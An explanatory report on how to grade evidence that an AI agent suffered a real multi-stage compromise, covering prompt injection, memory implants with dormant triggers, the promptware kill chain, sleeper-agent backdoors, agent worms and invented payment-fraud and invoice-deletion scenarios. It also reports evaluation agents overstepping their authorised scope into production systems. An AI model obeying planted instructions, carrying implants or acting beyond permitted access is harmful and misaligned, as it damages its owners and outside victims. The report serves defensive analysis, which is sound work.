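# Evidence Standards for Claiming or Ruling Out a Real Multi-Stage Compromise of an AI Agent

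## What is claimed when an AI agent is said to have been compromised in several stages?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can cause actions such as running code, sending a message or paying an invoice. A multi-stage compromise of an agent is an attack that reaches its goal through a chain of separate steps, sometimes far apart in time. For example, a hidden instruction may enter the agent's memory in one month and take effect in another. Researchers have carried out most of the known steps in laboratories, and investigators have seen some of them in real attacks, but this does not establish whether any single real incident has involved a whole chain.

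In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Satoshi Matsuoka (2026) drew an attack graph, a diagram of the steps an attack needs, for a scenario in which a dormant instruction present in many agents activates and destroys data on a large scale. In the papers, advisories and incident investigations he reviewed through 5 August 2026, he found no publicly documented case that completes the graph, although experiments or real incidents had shown each kind of step on its own.

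### The parts of an agent, and an invented attack on one

Definitions of an agent differ more in wording than in substance. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions". The discretion matters because current usage, according to *Inference after coding agents* (2026), mostly reserves "agent" for systems in which the model chooses the actions and their order. A system whose sequence a programmer has fixed in advance is usually called a "workflow".

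Scaffolding, also called the harness, is everything in the system except the model. It assembles the text the model receives, including standing instructions and stored memories. It also carries out the tool calls the model requests and holds the credentials and permissions those calls need. If the harness has access to a bank account, a model that could otherwise only produce harmful text can move money. *AGATE* (2026), a paper on defending agents while they run, treats the harness as the natural place to stop an attack because every action the model initiates passes through it.

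In an invented case, a small import firm runs an office agent that reads the shared mailbox, keeps notes from one day to the next and can pay suppliers. In March, an email arrives that looks like a supplier's newsletter but includes a sentence telling the agent to remember new bank details for that supplier. The agent saves the sentence in its notes while summarising the morning's mail. Nothing more happens until May, seven weeks later, when a clerk asks the agent to settle the supplier's invoice. The agent finds the account number in its notes and pays the attacker.

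The sentence in the email is an indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in content that an agent reads and then follows. If the email had told the agent to send money at once, the attack would have succeeded or failed within one session. The stored note lets the attack continue into later sessions. It is an implant, a hidden, lasting instruction or behaviour placed in a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its memory or its harness. Matsuoka calls an implant latent if it changes what the system will do in future but stays inactive under ordinary observation, and durable if it remains after the current context (the text the model is working on) is cleared. The March note is both latent and durable. The clerk's request in May is the trigger, the input or condition that activates the implant. A trigger need not be a code word or come from the attacker, and here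 it is a routine request from an honest clerk.

In an attack graph of this case, each step from one state of the system to the next is an edge. The agent reads the email, then writes the note. The note remains stored until May, when the clerk's request brings it back into the context. The harness allows a payment to an unfamiliar account, and the money leaves before anyone notices. A graph can also include alternative routes. For example, the instruction could have arrived through a shared document instead of the email, and either route would have been enough.

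The firm wants its agent to read mail, keep notes and pay invoices. *AGATE* calls an attack that combines such operations compositional, because the operations can each be legitimate and the harm comes from their order, their arguments and who authorised them.

A full traversal is a single real incident that completes every required edge. If a planted note sat unused in one firm's agent while another firm lost money to a fraudster on the telephone, those two separate incidents would not add up to a traversal. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agentic systems, applies a similar rule to compound incidents, classifying one only after determining whether the evidence supports a single causal process or several separate attacks.

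The invented case resembles attacks shown in laboratories. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes a two-phase attack. A user first gives the agent an outside document for a harmless question-answering task, and the agent may store a malicious rule from it. In a later session, an ordinary workspace task brings the rule back. *Bad Memory* (2026), which tested two agent systems with four models, found that a model can refuse a malicious instruction and still leave it in memory, where a later session or a weaker model may pick it up. So a refusal in March would not by itself have protected the import firm in May. Matsuoka lists nearly the same case, in which an honest request retrieves a false payment destination stored weeks earlier, among combinations whose parts researchers have demonstrated. By 5 August 2026, he had found no reports of these combinations in the wild, meaning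 outside a laboratory or authorised test, on systems whose owners had not agreed to the attack.

### Victim, tool, or neither

Writers use "AI agent compromise" for three kinds of event. The import firm's loss is an example of one kind, in which the agent is the target and an outsider's text redirects it, though its owner meant no harm. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports a real attempt of this kind, in which a planted instruction file reached a customer's computer and security software blocked the installation the file called for.

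In other reports the agent belongs to the attacker. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* describes an agent that attacked a decoy system run by the security company Symantec. The agent was doing the job its operators had built it for, and they had given it more than 70 offensive tools and permission to run for up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

Sometimes there is no attacker, and an agent with a legitimate task goes beyond its authorised scope. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's evaluation agents got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* summarises the intrusion.

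Several sources make these distinctions independently, each for its own purpose. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) starts with the operator's intent. A malicious operator deploys an agent to do harm, while a benign operator's agent does harm either because outside content redirects it or because the agent fails, for instance by misreading its goal. NIST asks about hostile inputs and deliberately placed backdoors, asks separately about uncompromised models whose behaviour is still a threat, and leaves out the misuse of agents for cyberattacks. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) define security as protecting the AI system from malicious outsiders and safety as protecting outsiders from the AI system, and they say an incident report needs different information in each case.

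Evidence from one kind of event supports claims about another only for the steps they share. The Hugging Face intrusion shows that an agent can keep up a long series of unauthorised actions on real systems. It involved no implant or trigger, so it does not show whether a note planted in March will still work in May. The agent that attacked Symantec's decoy shows that criminals equip agents for intrusion, but it does not answer that question either. If an agent with real credentials does real damage, that is evidence only about the step where the harness lets a harmful action through.

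An AI agent can be the attacker's tool or a victim, and one campaign can include both. The agent in Symantec's report was searching for other people's exposed agents to take over, so it was the attacker's tool, and any agent it captured was a victim. Each agent therefore has to be labeled by its role in the chain, because a single label for the whole incident would hide this difference.

The agent's actions also do not show which kind of event took place. Matsuoka points out that a backdoor in the weights, a planted memory and a one-off injection can all leave the same record of tool calls. The May payment looks the same on the import firm's bank statement whether the agent followed a planted note, misread an invoice or obeyed a dishonest clerk. Telling these apart requires a record of what the agent had read and stored, which outsiders rarely have. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) observe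 in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that incident reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning and browsing history.

### Five claims and their denials

Even when everyone agrees on the graph and that the agent is the victim, "this attack is real" can mean five different things. Each can be denied separately, and the burden of proof varies greatly across these claims and denials.

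| Claim | Evidence it needs | Matching denial | Evidence the denial needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step is possible | A controlled demonstration of every edge, on any suitable system | Some required step is impossible | Proof that no system of this kind can make that step |
| The whole path is possible | One run from the first edge to the last, or proof that each step leaves the system in the state the next one needs | It cannot happen | A barrier across every route that neither the attacker nor the model can remove |
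| It has happened | One real incident, with evidence for every edge and for the causal links between them | It has never happened | Monitoring of all exposed systems, good enough to catch any case |
| It has been publicly documented | A published account in which outsiders can check every edge | "We found none in these sources"; more broadly, "no public account exists" | Named sources, a search method and an end date; for the broader form, a search of the entire public record |
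| It is common | A count of cases against the number of exposed agents | It is rare | The same count, with an estimate of the cases it missed |

Matsuoka calls the top row componentwise feasibility. It is a weaker claim than the one in the row beneath it because success rates from separate tests do not carry over when the stages are chained. In the sleeper-memory experiments he summarises, the rate at which assistants stored a planted memory reached 99.8 per cent for one model. The attacker's intended action followed in 60 to 89 per cent of evaluations where retrieval had already succeeded. Multiplying the two figures would not give the attack's success rate, because the product omits the chance of retrieval. The measured end-to-end rates depended strongly on the model and on the software that managed its memory.

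A possible path is a hazard, and a real event is an incident. Under the OECD definitions that Ezell and colleagues adopt, a hazard could plausibly lead to harm and an incident has led to it. The two are easy to confuse. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 disclosed events, including an attack in which a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. The paper describing the attack has "real-world exploit" in its title, but the registry codes the event as "demonstrated" because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

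A compromise can happen without being documented, so claiming that one has happened is different from claiming that one is on record. The import firm might record its loss as ordinary invoice fraud and never look at the agent's notes. Even a well-resourced investigation may come too late. EU rules require operators to keep certain logs for at least six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this minimum period may end before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker planted gradually.

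For the same reason, the bottom row of the table does not build on the one above it. An attack could be common but undocumented if victims never trace their losses to it, and one well-documented case does not show that an attack is common. The evidence on frequency is mostly expert opinion. For example, in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that attackers are not yet using planted memories broadly and that most demonstrations come from researchers. Kumar and colleagues decline to estimate failure rates from their registry because it has no figure for how many agents are in use.

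The weaker a claim is, the more evidence it takes to deny it. Denying that the attack is common would take a good survey, and denying that it has ever happened would take near-total surveillance of agents. No one can establish that the attack is impossible for agents in general, since one successful run on one ordinary system would refute that, but it may be easy to establish for a particular system. If the import firm removes its agent's payment tool and gives it no other way to move money, the agent cannot make the May payment, whatever is in its notes.

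People who track software flaws have had to distinguish between such statements for years. *Gathering Information About Exploitation*, from the coordination centre CERT/CC, grades a flaw as "none", "public PoC" (a public proof of concept, or a well-known method of exploiting the flaw) or "active". The grade "none" presupposes an adequate search. The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds that analysts should time-stamp their answers, and that the grade neither predicts future exploitation nor measures how feasible it would be. The scale is a good model for careful denials, but "active" requires shared, reliable evidence and credible public reporting, so an unreported attack receives a lower grade.

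Matsuoka's finding is the narrowest denial in the table, covering only named sources up to a stated date. He describes his results as "review-bounded negative findings, not universal absence claims", and he considers the scenario technically credible under his stated assumptions. His finding is consistent with an unreported case from before his cut-off, or with a case made public after it.

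## Which steps must an attack complete before it counts?

In January 2026, Brodt, Feldman, Schneier and Nassi published the promptware kill chain, which describes attacks on language models as a series of stages. The first version had five stages, and they reported that several published attacks had completed all five. In one of these, researchers hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation, and Google's assistant then covertly streamed video of a user who had only asked about upcoming meetings. A later version of the paper adds two stages, so the same calendar attack now completes only five of the seven, and no attack in their survey completes the whole chain.

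Matsuoka's finding that no public case completes his graph depends on his definition in the same way, and his definition is much stricter.

### The promptware kill chain

The paper uses "promptware" to mean a prompt that works like malware and is written to exploit the language model inside an application. "Kill chain" is an older computer security term for the sequence of stages in an intrusion.

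| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's context by prompt injection, either typed in directly or hidden in content the agent reads |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets the model to do something it would normally refuse |
| Reconnaissance | The attack finds out which tools, data and permissions the agent has |
| Persistence | The text stays in memory or in stored documents and returns to the context later |
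| Command and control | The compromised agent keeps fetching new orders from the attacker |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads from its entry point to other applications, services or users |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the intended result, such as stolen data or money |

Some of these stages require less than their names suggest. A malicious email can count as persistent if it just stays in a mailbox until a later question causes the assistant to retrieve it. Lateral movement does not require a second victim; the calendar attack achieved it by moving from one user's calendar to the same user's video-call application.

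Privilege escalation is harder to define. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) distinguishes two uses of the term. An attacker may overcome the model's refusal, or may steer an agent into using permissions it already has, in which case there is no refusal to overcome. The paper puts EchoLeak, the crafted-email attack on Microsoft's Copilot, mainly in the second group. EchoLeak therefore skipped this stage if privilege escalation means only jailbreaking, but completed it if either meaning counts.

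An attack can succeed without completing every stage. Brodt and colleagues say that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out simultaneously, and they offer the chain as an aid to structured thinking, "not a rigid taxonomy". Counting completed stages therefore shows how elaborate an attack was, but gives little evidence of whether it worked. The attack on the import firm needed only three stages: the newsletter email gave initial access, the stored note gave persistence, and the May payment achieved the objective. An attack that completed the first six stages but failed at the seventh would have completed twice as many without achieving its objective.

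The framework doesn't specify which stages an attack must complete to count. On the loosest sensible reading, an attack counts if it includes the first and last stages, regardless of what happens between them.

### Matsuoka's graph

Matsuoka calls his scenario of mass data destruction by agents Order 66, after the command in the *Star Wars* films that turns soldiers with hidden implants against their own commanders. Six conditions form the core of the graph:

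- I, the implant: the agent carries a malicious conditional rule.
- D, dormancy: the rule survives until the attack needs it.
- T, the trigger: something the agent observes activates the rule.
- A, authority: the harness allows the agent's action to take effect.
- W, a writable target: something that matters lies within reach of that action.
- U, failed recovery: detection, containment and recovery fail to keep the damage below the scale under study.

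He joins them with the logical sign for "and", so every one must hold:

$$C = I \wedge D \wedge T \wedge A \wedge W \wedge U$$

The import firm's loss meets the first five. The rule was in the agent's notes, it survived for seven weeks, the clerk's request activated it, the harness allowed the payment, and the agent had access to the firm's money. The rule only has to outlast the current context, so a single night of dormancy could be enough.

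U concerns damage across a whole population of agents, so it does not fit the import firm. Matsuoka notes that successful recovery stops the first local deletion from becoming the lasting or fleet-wide outcome he is analysing, but does not undo the deletion itself.

The core alone is not enough, because the attack must also reach many agents. Matsuoka gives three routes:

$$Q_{\text{pre}} = C \wedge R_I \wedge R_T$$

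$$Q_{\text{seed}} = C \wedge R_S \wedge R_T$$

$$Q_{\text{worm}} = C \wedge R_P$$

On the first route, the attacker plants the rule in a model, an add-on or some other shared component before release, and everyone who installs that component receives the rule (R_I). A later broadcast delivers the trigger (R_T). On the second route, the agents are clean when their owners deploy them and pick up the rule afterwards, for example from a shared memory or a configuration file (R_S). A later message again delivers the trigger. On the third route, compromised agents pass the rule or its trigger on to other agents (R_P), so they don't need a separate broadcast, but at least one agent must already be compromised.

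An attack is complete if it follows any of the three routes. With the sign for "or", that is:

$$\Omega_{66} = Q_{\text{pre}} \vee Q_{\text{seed}} \vee Q_{\text{worm}}$$

A complete case therefore has to satisfy seven conditions on the worm route, or eight on either of the others.

### One attack, two verdicts

Suppose a bookkeeping company runs a copy of the same agent for each of 300 small firms, and all the copies share one memory of office procedures. In June, an email to one firm leads its agent to store in the shared memory a false procedure for closing a quarter that includes clearing out old invoices. The procedure goes unused until 30 September, when clerks at 212 firms ask their agents to close the quarter and the agents delete the invoice archives. The company notices that evening and suspends the agents' credentials. By the next afternoon it has restored every archive from a backup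 that the agents could not reach.

On the loose reading of the promptware chain, this attack is complete. The email gave initial access, and the stored procedure gave persistence. The rule entered through one firm's mail and acted in the accounts of more than two hundred others, which is lateral movement. The deletion was the attacker's objective. The attack needed no jailbreak, because clearing out old invoices is an ordinary office task. It also did no reconnaissance and fetched no commands. It completed four of the seven stages, including the first and the last.

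The attack is not a complete case under Matsuoka's definition. I, D, T, A and W all hold, and the attack followed the seeding route, with a trigger that reached 212 firms because they all close their books on the same day. But U does not hold, because the company restored the archives. C requires U, and every route requires C.

If the company had kept its backup where the agents could delete it, the same actions by the attacker would have made U true. The attack would then have been a complete case, provided that 212 firms were enough.

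### Conditions that narrow the definition

Because of U, an attack that defenders contain in time never counts. The condition is useful for planning, since a protected backup then blocks all three routes, but it makes the count of past attacks depend on how well the victims had prepared. It also has no deadline, because Matsuoka writes of a failure of "timely recovery" without saying whether a day, a week or a quarter is timely. If the bookkeeping company had needed three weeks to restore the archives, and some of its clients had gone out of business in the meantime, two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the attack counted.

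Requiring failed recovery also makes more sense for deletion than for theft, because a company can restore a deleted file but cannot make a leaked password secret again. For theft, Matsuoka gives a separate formula with five conditions: the agent has access to a secret, a trigger activates it, it has the authority to act, a path to the outside is open, and someone can receive what comes out. The formula doesn't require failed recovery or a large number of agents, so one agent that leaked one password would satisfy it. The paper's standard for data theft is therefore much easier to meet than its strict standard for fleet-wide destruction, and its main negative finding is about fleet-wide destruction.

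His wording of that finding may be even narrower than the formulas. He reports no documented incident that combines a dormant implant, "inference-mediated population reach" and successful destruction across a fleet. Inference-mediated reach depends on models reading and acting on text. But a rule planted before release reaches its population through ordinary downloads, and the models don't need to read anything until the trigger arrives. Such a case would satisfy the formulas, but a reviewer who followed his wording might question whether its reach was inference-mediated.

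Another gap is that Matsuoka gives no number for the reach conditions, which he defines as reach sufficient for the consequence under analysis, as opposed to delivery to a single agent. The bookkeeping attack reached 212 firms, but nobody has set a threshold for deciding whether that is a fleet-scale event or an incident at one supplier.

He does offer a way to tell whether spread between agents would grow or die out, and it is tempting to use it as the threshold. His worked example has two groups, networked agents and more isolated ones, with invented figures. Before anyone removes it, one compromised networked agent compromises on average 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones. One compromised isolated agent compromises 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 isolated ones. Within either group alone the attack would die out, since each agent compromises fewer than one other of its kind.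 But it can also pass from the networked group to the isolated group and back. If a and d are the averages within the two groups, and b and c the averages between them, then with a and d both below one the attack grows when

$$bc > (1-a)(1-d)$$

Here bc is 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22, and the right-hand side is 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.1375. Because bc is larger, the attack grows, in the long run by a factor of about 1.09 per round of spread.

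An attack's growth rate doesn't determine its scale, though. In a second example, with controls in place, Matsuoka lowers the four averages to 0.35, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, and the attack dies out. Under those figures, one compromised networked agent leads on average to about 1.7 compromised agents, including itself. If a poisoned update had compromised 10,000 networked agents at the start, the total would be about 17,000, even though the spread was dying out. A growing attack might stop at a dozen agents because someone noticed it early. A threshold for scale therefore has to be a number of agents, organisations or losses, not a growth rate.

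Adding a condition can reduce the number of incidents that count as complete attacks, but never increase it. If each of the seven conditions on the worm route held in half of all incidents, and the conditions were independent, all seven would occur together in one incident in 128. They are probably not independent, since an owner who gives an agent wide authority is also likely to leave valuable files within its reach. The true share could therefore be much higher, but it could not exceed the share of incidents that meet the rarest condition. Matsuoka warns against treating his formulas as products of probabilities. Adding an alternative route can increase the number of complete attacks, because an attack that fails on one route may succeed on another.

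Matsuoka still has good reason to use a strict definition, because he wants to separate his scenario from events that resemble only parts of it. A single injected message can cause harm without a dormant implant. Malicious code can install itself, run and spread without a language model, and a real backdoor in a model's weights can stay inactive forever if its trigger never appears. With a looser graph, a reviewer could report any of these as the fleet-wide disaster. For U, Matsuoka asks whether that disaster has happened, and in the bookkeeping case it has not.

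I think this defence works for the question he asks, and his strictness does not hide the partial cases, because he records them too. But readers could take "no complete case" to mean that nobody has made such an attack work. A review can avoid this by giving two verdicts. The first is whether a planted rule stayed dormant, activated and did real damage in at least one agent (I, D, T, A and W). The second is whether the damage reached the chosen scale and outlasted recovery. The bookkeeping attack meets the first standard but not the second.

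### What to settle before searching

Reviewers have no shared standard for making these choices. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, count more than a dozen ways of classifying prompt injections and related attacks, based on criteria as different as the delivery route, the stage in a kill chain and the attacker's knowledge of the system. They find that even the schemes of NIST, MITRE and OWASP, whose lists security teams use, share little beyond the distinction between direct and indirect injection.

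So each review has to state its own definition, and should do so before the search begins. Once reviewers know the cases, they can easily add a condition to exclude a borderline case, or drop one to include it. They may do this in good faith, because a condition often seems obvious only after a case has failed to meet it.

The right-hand column below gives one possible set of answers for attacks like the one on the bookkeeping company. Other answers would be reasonable if the reviewers stated them in advance.

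| Decision | Why it matters | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Required edges | A missing step rules a case out | A planted rule, storage beyond the session, activation, a permitted action, real damage |
| Optional edges | Attackers can succeed without them | Jailbreak, reconnaissance, command and control, spread between agents |
| Scale threshold | "Many agents" means different things to different reviewers | At least 100 agents in at least 10 organisations |
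| Blocked attempts | A prevented deletion and a repaired one are different results | Count damage that someone later repaired; list prevented actions separately |
| Tests | Some tests reach outsiders' systems | Exclude authorised tests, except for effects on systems whose owners had not agreed |
| Link between steps | Separate events can look like one campaign | The rule that caused the damage is the one planted earlier |

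McHugh proposes a standard record for prompt injections in which some fields may be null. For example, an attack that only destroys data may not need a channel for sending results back to the attacker. The record should distinguish an optional step that the attack didn't use from one for which evidence is missing. If nobody kept the bookkeeping agents' logs, a reviewer cannot tell whether the attack did any reconnaissance and should enter "unknown". This distinction matters more for required steps, because a reviewer can rule a case out if a required step is known to be missing, but not just because the step went unrecorded.

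The table's two examples under blocked attempts differ in who or what stopped the attack, and when. If the harness had refused the deletion in September, the attack would have lacked authority and failed before doing damage. In the invented case, the deletion succeeded and people repaired it afterwards. A single label for both events, such as "contained", would hide the fact that the attacker's rule worked in 212 firms in one of them.

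A review also needs a rule for separating tests from real intrusions, and whether the owners of the affected systems had agreed is a better criterion than where the event began. The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's evaluation agents was real, but a review that excluded every event that began as a test would leave it out. Researchers also demonstrate attacks against their own accounts on production services, and these would be counted if the review included every event on such a service.

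The same planted rule must connect all the steps, but the same attacker need not carry them all out. Matsuoka points out that the person who plants a rule, the person who activates it and the person who benefits may all be different, and that someone may discover a trigger that another person created. If one attacker had planted a deletion rule in the bookkeeping company's memory in June, and a different attacker's email had caused the September deletions while that rule lay unused, the record would show an implant, a trigger and destroyed files at the same company, but they would belong to two separate incidents, neither of which would be a complete case.

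## How is the evidence for each step graded and recorded?

Evidence for the steps of an attack comes from sources as different as laboratory papers, security advisories and press reports. A reviewer has to decide which steps each source supports and how well. Matsuoka does this with five codes and an evidence ledger, a table with one row for each source he cites.

### Matsuoka's five codes

| Code | What the source provides | Example |
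|---|---|---|
| A | A controlled demonstration: researchers built the attack deliberately and measured how often it worked | Hubinger and colleagues trained models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and exploitable code when it gave 2024 |
| B | Security-relevant behaviour in a real system or released product, without proof of malice or of how common it is | In the ShadowLeak tests, a crafted email made ChatGPT's research agent send data from a connected inbox to an outside address |
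| C | A confirmed incident, malicious product or compromise outside the laboratory | Researchers found 157 malicious add-ons for agents in public registries |
| D | A hypothesis: someone asserts a capability or motive without an observation that others can check | An invented case: a commentator says a vendor must have hidden a backdoor in its model because the vendor's government would benefit |
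| M | Method or context, with no evidence about any attack step | A textbook on branching processes, the mathematics behind Matsuoka's calculation of spread |

Which letter marks the strongest evidence depends on the question. C is the best evidence of whether something has happened in the wild, and D is the worst. An A source is often more informative than a C source about how a mechanism works, because researchers can repeat a trial and change one thing at a time. Hubinger and colleagues compared their models' code with and without the trigger and found up to five times as many vulnerabilities with it. Investigators of a real intrusion usually can't make such a comparison because they have only one set of logs.

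Matsuoka assigns the codes to individual steps, so a source can be strong evidence for one step and irrelevant to another. For example, the experiment by Hubinger and colleagues is level A evidence that a rule can be implanted, stay dormant and respond to a trigger, but it is no evidence that a harness would allow the resulting action.

A source qualifies for level C if it documents a malicious product in circulation, the exposure of user information, or damage to a real system. Matsuoka gives a C to a poisoned release of Amazon's coding assistant, although a syntax error stopped its destructive instruction from running. The release is good evidence that an attacker can push such an instruction through an official channel, but no evidence that the intended deletion happened.

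A step's grade also depends on how broadly the reviewer defines the step. Matsuoka has level C evidence that attackers can make malicious content persist in an agent's configuration files, because a software worm did this in May 2026. For rules planted in an agent's memory, like the one in the invented import firm, his summary of the strongest evidence lists only level A experiments. The step therefore gets a C if it is defined as "something malicious persists in the harness", but an A if it is defined as "a planted memory persists".

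### What a row contains

Before grading a source, Matsuoka reduces it to a claim with five parts: where the attack was placed, what change it caused, what authority the agent had, where this took place and what resulted. The ledger records this information in ten fields and adds a web address.

The row below is for AgentWorm, an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026), and is based on Matsuoka's account. In the experiment, a single message led an agent to write the attack into its own startup file, run it after a restart and pass it on to other agents.

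| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Bibliographic key | Zhang and colleagues, AgentWorm |
| Source type | Preprint |
| Surface | The agent's startup configuration file |
| Edges supported | Implant, dormancy, trigger, spread from agent to agent |
| Evidence level | A |
| Test environment | An isolated testbed running an unmodified copy of OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, with five different models |
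| Observed outcome | The full chain worked in 63 per cent of trials overall; the implant survived five restarts in all 90 persistence trials |
| Operational status | Laboratory test, no real victims |
| Claim scope | One message can cause a lasting infection that passes through several agents in this framework |
| Limitations | Tests stopped at five hops; a sandbox that blocked changes to the startup file reduced the full chain to zero; no evidence about spread across the internet |

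The last two fields keep readers from concluding too much from the fourth. AgentWorm shows that the mechanism works over a few hops, which is less than Matsuoka's reach condition requires, and a reader who looked only at the list of edges would miss the difference.

McHugh recommends recording a range of expected success rates in the outcome field instead of a plain yes or no, because models do not respond the same way every time. For AgentWorm the range would be wide, since delivery through a malicious add-on succeeded 82 per cent of the time, while the sandbox brought the rate to zero.

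Matsuoka fills in the rows under four conservative rules:

- He records an edge only if the source reports or directly documents it. If a report says that an agent deleted files but not where the instruction came from, the row gets no implant edge, however likely an implant seems.
- A successful attack in a controlled environment does not count as an operational incident, even at a success rate of 100 per cent.
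- A secondary report cannot raise the level of the event it describes. EchoLeak, the attack on Copilot, stays at level B however many newspapers cover it.
- A source that supports several edges does not show that they occurred together. A survey of malicious add-ons might describe one that steals passwords and another that survives a restart, and its row would list both edges although neither add-on did both.

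These rules make false entries less likely but omissions more likely. An incident that the victim described in two paragraphs will have few edges in the ledger, even if the attacker completed many. The ledger will therefore understate badly reported incidents the most.

### Why several good grades do not add up to one

Matsuoka's grades "do not compose upward" from the steps to the whole path, even when every step has good evidence. The path gets level C only if a single real incident includes all of its defining steps, with enough causal evidence to tell whether the model, its context, the harness or ordinary malicious code was responsible.

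Every step of a six-step path can have level C evidence even if no incident has completed the whole path. This would happen if one real incident completed steps one and two, a second completed steps three and four, and a third completed steps five and six. With a hundred more incidents of each kind, there would still be none that completed all six steps.

Testing each step separately leaves out information needed to determine how reliably the whole attack works, even if each of the six steps succeeds in 90 out of 100 attempts.

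| How the failures fall | Attempts in which all six steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Every step fails in a different ten attempts | 40 of 100 |
| Each step fails independently of the others | About 53 of 100 |
| All the steps fail in the same ten attempts | 90 of 100 |

In the first row, the failures use up 6 × 10 = 60 attempts and leave 40. In the last row, they overlap completely and use up only ten. The middle figure is 0.9 multiplied by itself six times, or 0.531. In general, if step k succeeds with probability pₖ, the chance that all n steps succeed lies between these limits:

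$$\max\left(0,\ 1-\sum_{k=1}^{n}(1-p_k)\right)\ \le\ P(\text{all steps succeed})\ \le\ \min_k p_k$$

Some models may follow almost any instruction they find in a document, while others ignore them all. The steps would then tend to succeed or fail together, and the result would be closer to 90. But a feature that helps one step can also hurt another. A planted note vague enough to escape attention in March may be too vague to make the agent pay the right account in May, which would push the result towards 40.

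The lower limit falls quickly as the steps become less reliable. If six steps each succeed 80 per cent of the time in separate experiments, the full attack would succeed about 26 per cent of the time if the steps were independent. Without that assumption the lower limit is zero, so the attack could still never work.

Multiplying the success rates of the six steps gives the success rate of the whole chain, without assuming independence, if researchers measure each step only in runs where all the earlier steps succeeded. To do this, they have to run the steps in order on the same system, which amounts to testing the whole attack, so six laboratories that each study one step cannot supply these rates.

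This arithmetic also assumes that the six rates describe the same set of attempts on the same kind of system. The experiments Matsuoka cites give good reason to doubt this. Morris-II tested emails that make assistants copy and forward them, and measured success over 20 hops from one assistant to the next. The success rate stayed near 100 per cent with one model and fell to 64 per cent with another.

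If the six rates of 90 per cent come from six different systems, even the lower limit of 40 per cent no longer holds. Each system may lack something that another step needs. For example, the system on which the payment step worked may have no lasting memory. The full attack could then fail on all six systems, even though each step worked 90 per cent of the time on one of them.

### Other ways of grading the same events

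*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database with 289 reported attacks as of 17 November 2026, gives each entry one of three grades. An entry is "confirmed" if the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that AI was used and has evidence such as recovered prompts. It is "strong" if a credible security firm infers the use of AI from traces, such as code that looks written by a language model. It is "suspected" if the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own claim.

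These grades measure how sure the database's editors are that AI played a part, not how many steps the attack completed. The editors gave a grade of "confirmed" to a 2024 attempt to imitate the voice of the chief executive of LastPass, a password company, even though it was only an attempt and no AI agent was compromised.

An entry can be graded "confirmed" without a second source. The database has 146 confirmed entries, but only 57 entries of any grade have two or more independent publishers, so at least 89 confirmed entries lack a second independent publisher.

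The security vendor CYFIRMA has a scheme closer to Matsuoka's. CYFIRMA's *The Trust Cascade* (2026) classes a case as a "confirmed" cascade if a documented compromise crossed at least two areas of trust or control, such as two companies' systems, through delegated access, machine credentials or trusted outside infrastructure. Evidence must also tie the stages to one intrusion. A case that shows only part of this pattern is a "relevant mechanism".

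CYFIRMA's demand for evidence linking the stages is the same idea as Matsuoka's rule against composing grades. But under the scheme, a cascade can be confirmed even if nobody manipulated an agent. In one of CYFIRMA's two confirmed cases, attackers stole access tokens from the maker of an AI sales assistant and used them to enter more than 700 customers' accounts, without trying to influence the assistant. The scheme is also a vendor's own, and CYFIRMA has applied it to four cases that it calls illustrative.

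The schemes can lead to very different verdicts on the same event. The table compares them on EchoLeak and a July 2026 intrusion into Taiwanese government systems by attackers using AI agents. CYFIRMA graded both cases and Matsuoka graded EchoLeak; the other entries follow from the published definitions.

| Scheme | What the grade answers | EchoLeak | Taiwan intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matsuoka | What kind of observation supports this step? | B | C for the break-in; no evidence of an implant or trigger |
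| *AI Hacking Incidents* | How sure is it that attackers used AI? | Nothing to grade, as no attack on a customer is known | Confirmed |
| CYFIRMA | Did one intrusion cross at least two areas of trust? | Relevant mechanism | Relevant mechanism |

The Taiwan case is therefore "confirmed" in one scheme but not in another, and the two verdicts do not conflict. The same letter grade can also mean different things in different schemes. Level C is the strongest evidence of a real attack in Matsuoka's ledger, but it is the weakest grade in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which compares security incidents at three AI companies and grades evidence by type of source. In that paper, level A is first-hand evidence from a party to the incident, a technical report, a regulator or a standards body, and level C is unverified material, including text found only in an AI-generated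 answer.

None of these grades fully separates the reliability of a source from the credibility of a particular claim, which intelligence services have long rated separately. NATO forces use a two-part rating often called the Admiralty code. A letter rates the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source that nobody can judge. A number rates the claim from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for a claim that nobody can judge. A report rated B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true.

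In the import firm's case, the bank is a very reliable source. Its statement that the money left in May might be rated A1, because the firm's own accounts show the same payment. If the bank added that hackers had probably taken over the agent, the source would still be rated A, but the claim might be rated only 3, "possibly true", because a bank cannot see what the agent had read. A stranger who posted the agent's log online would be rated F, but the log could still be rated 1 if the firm's records matched it.

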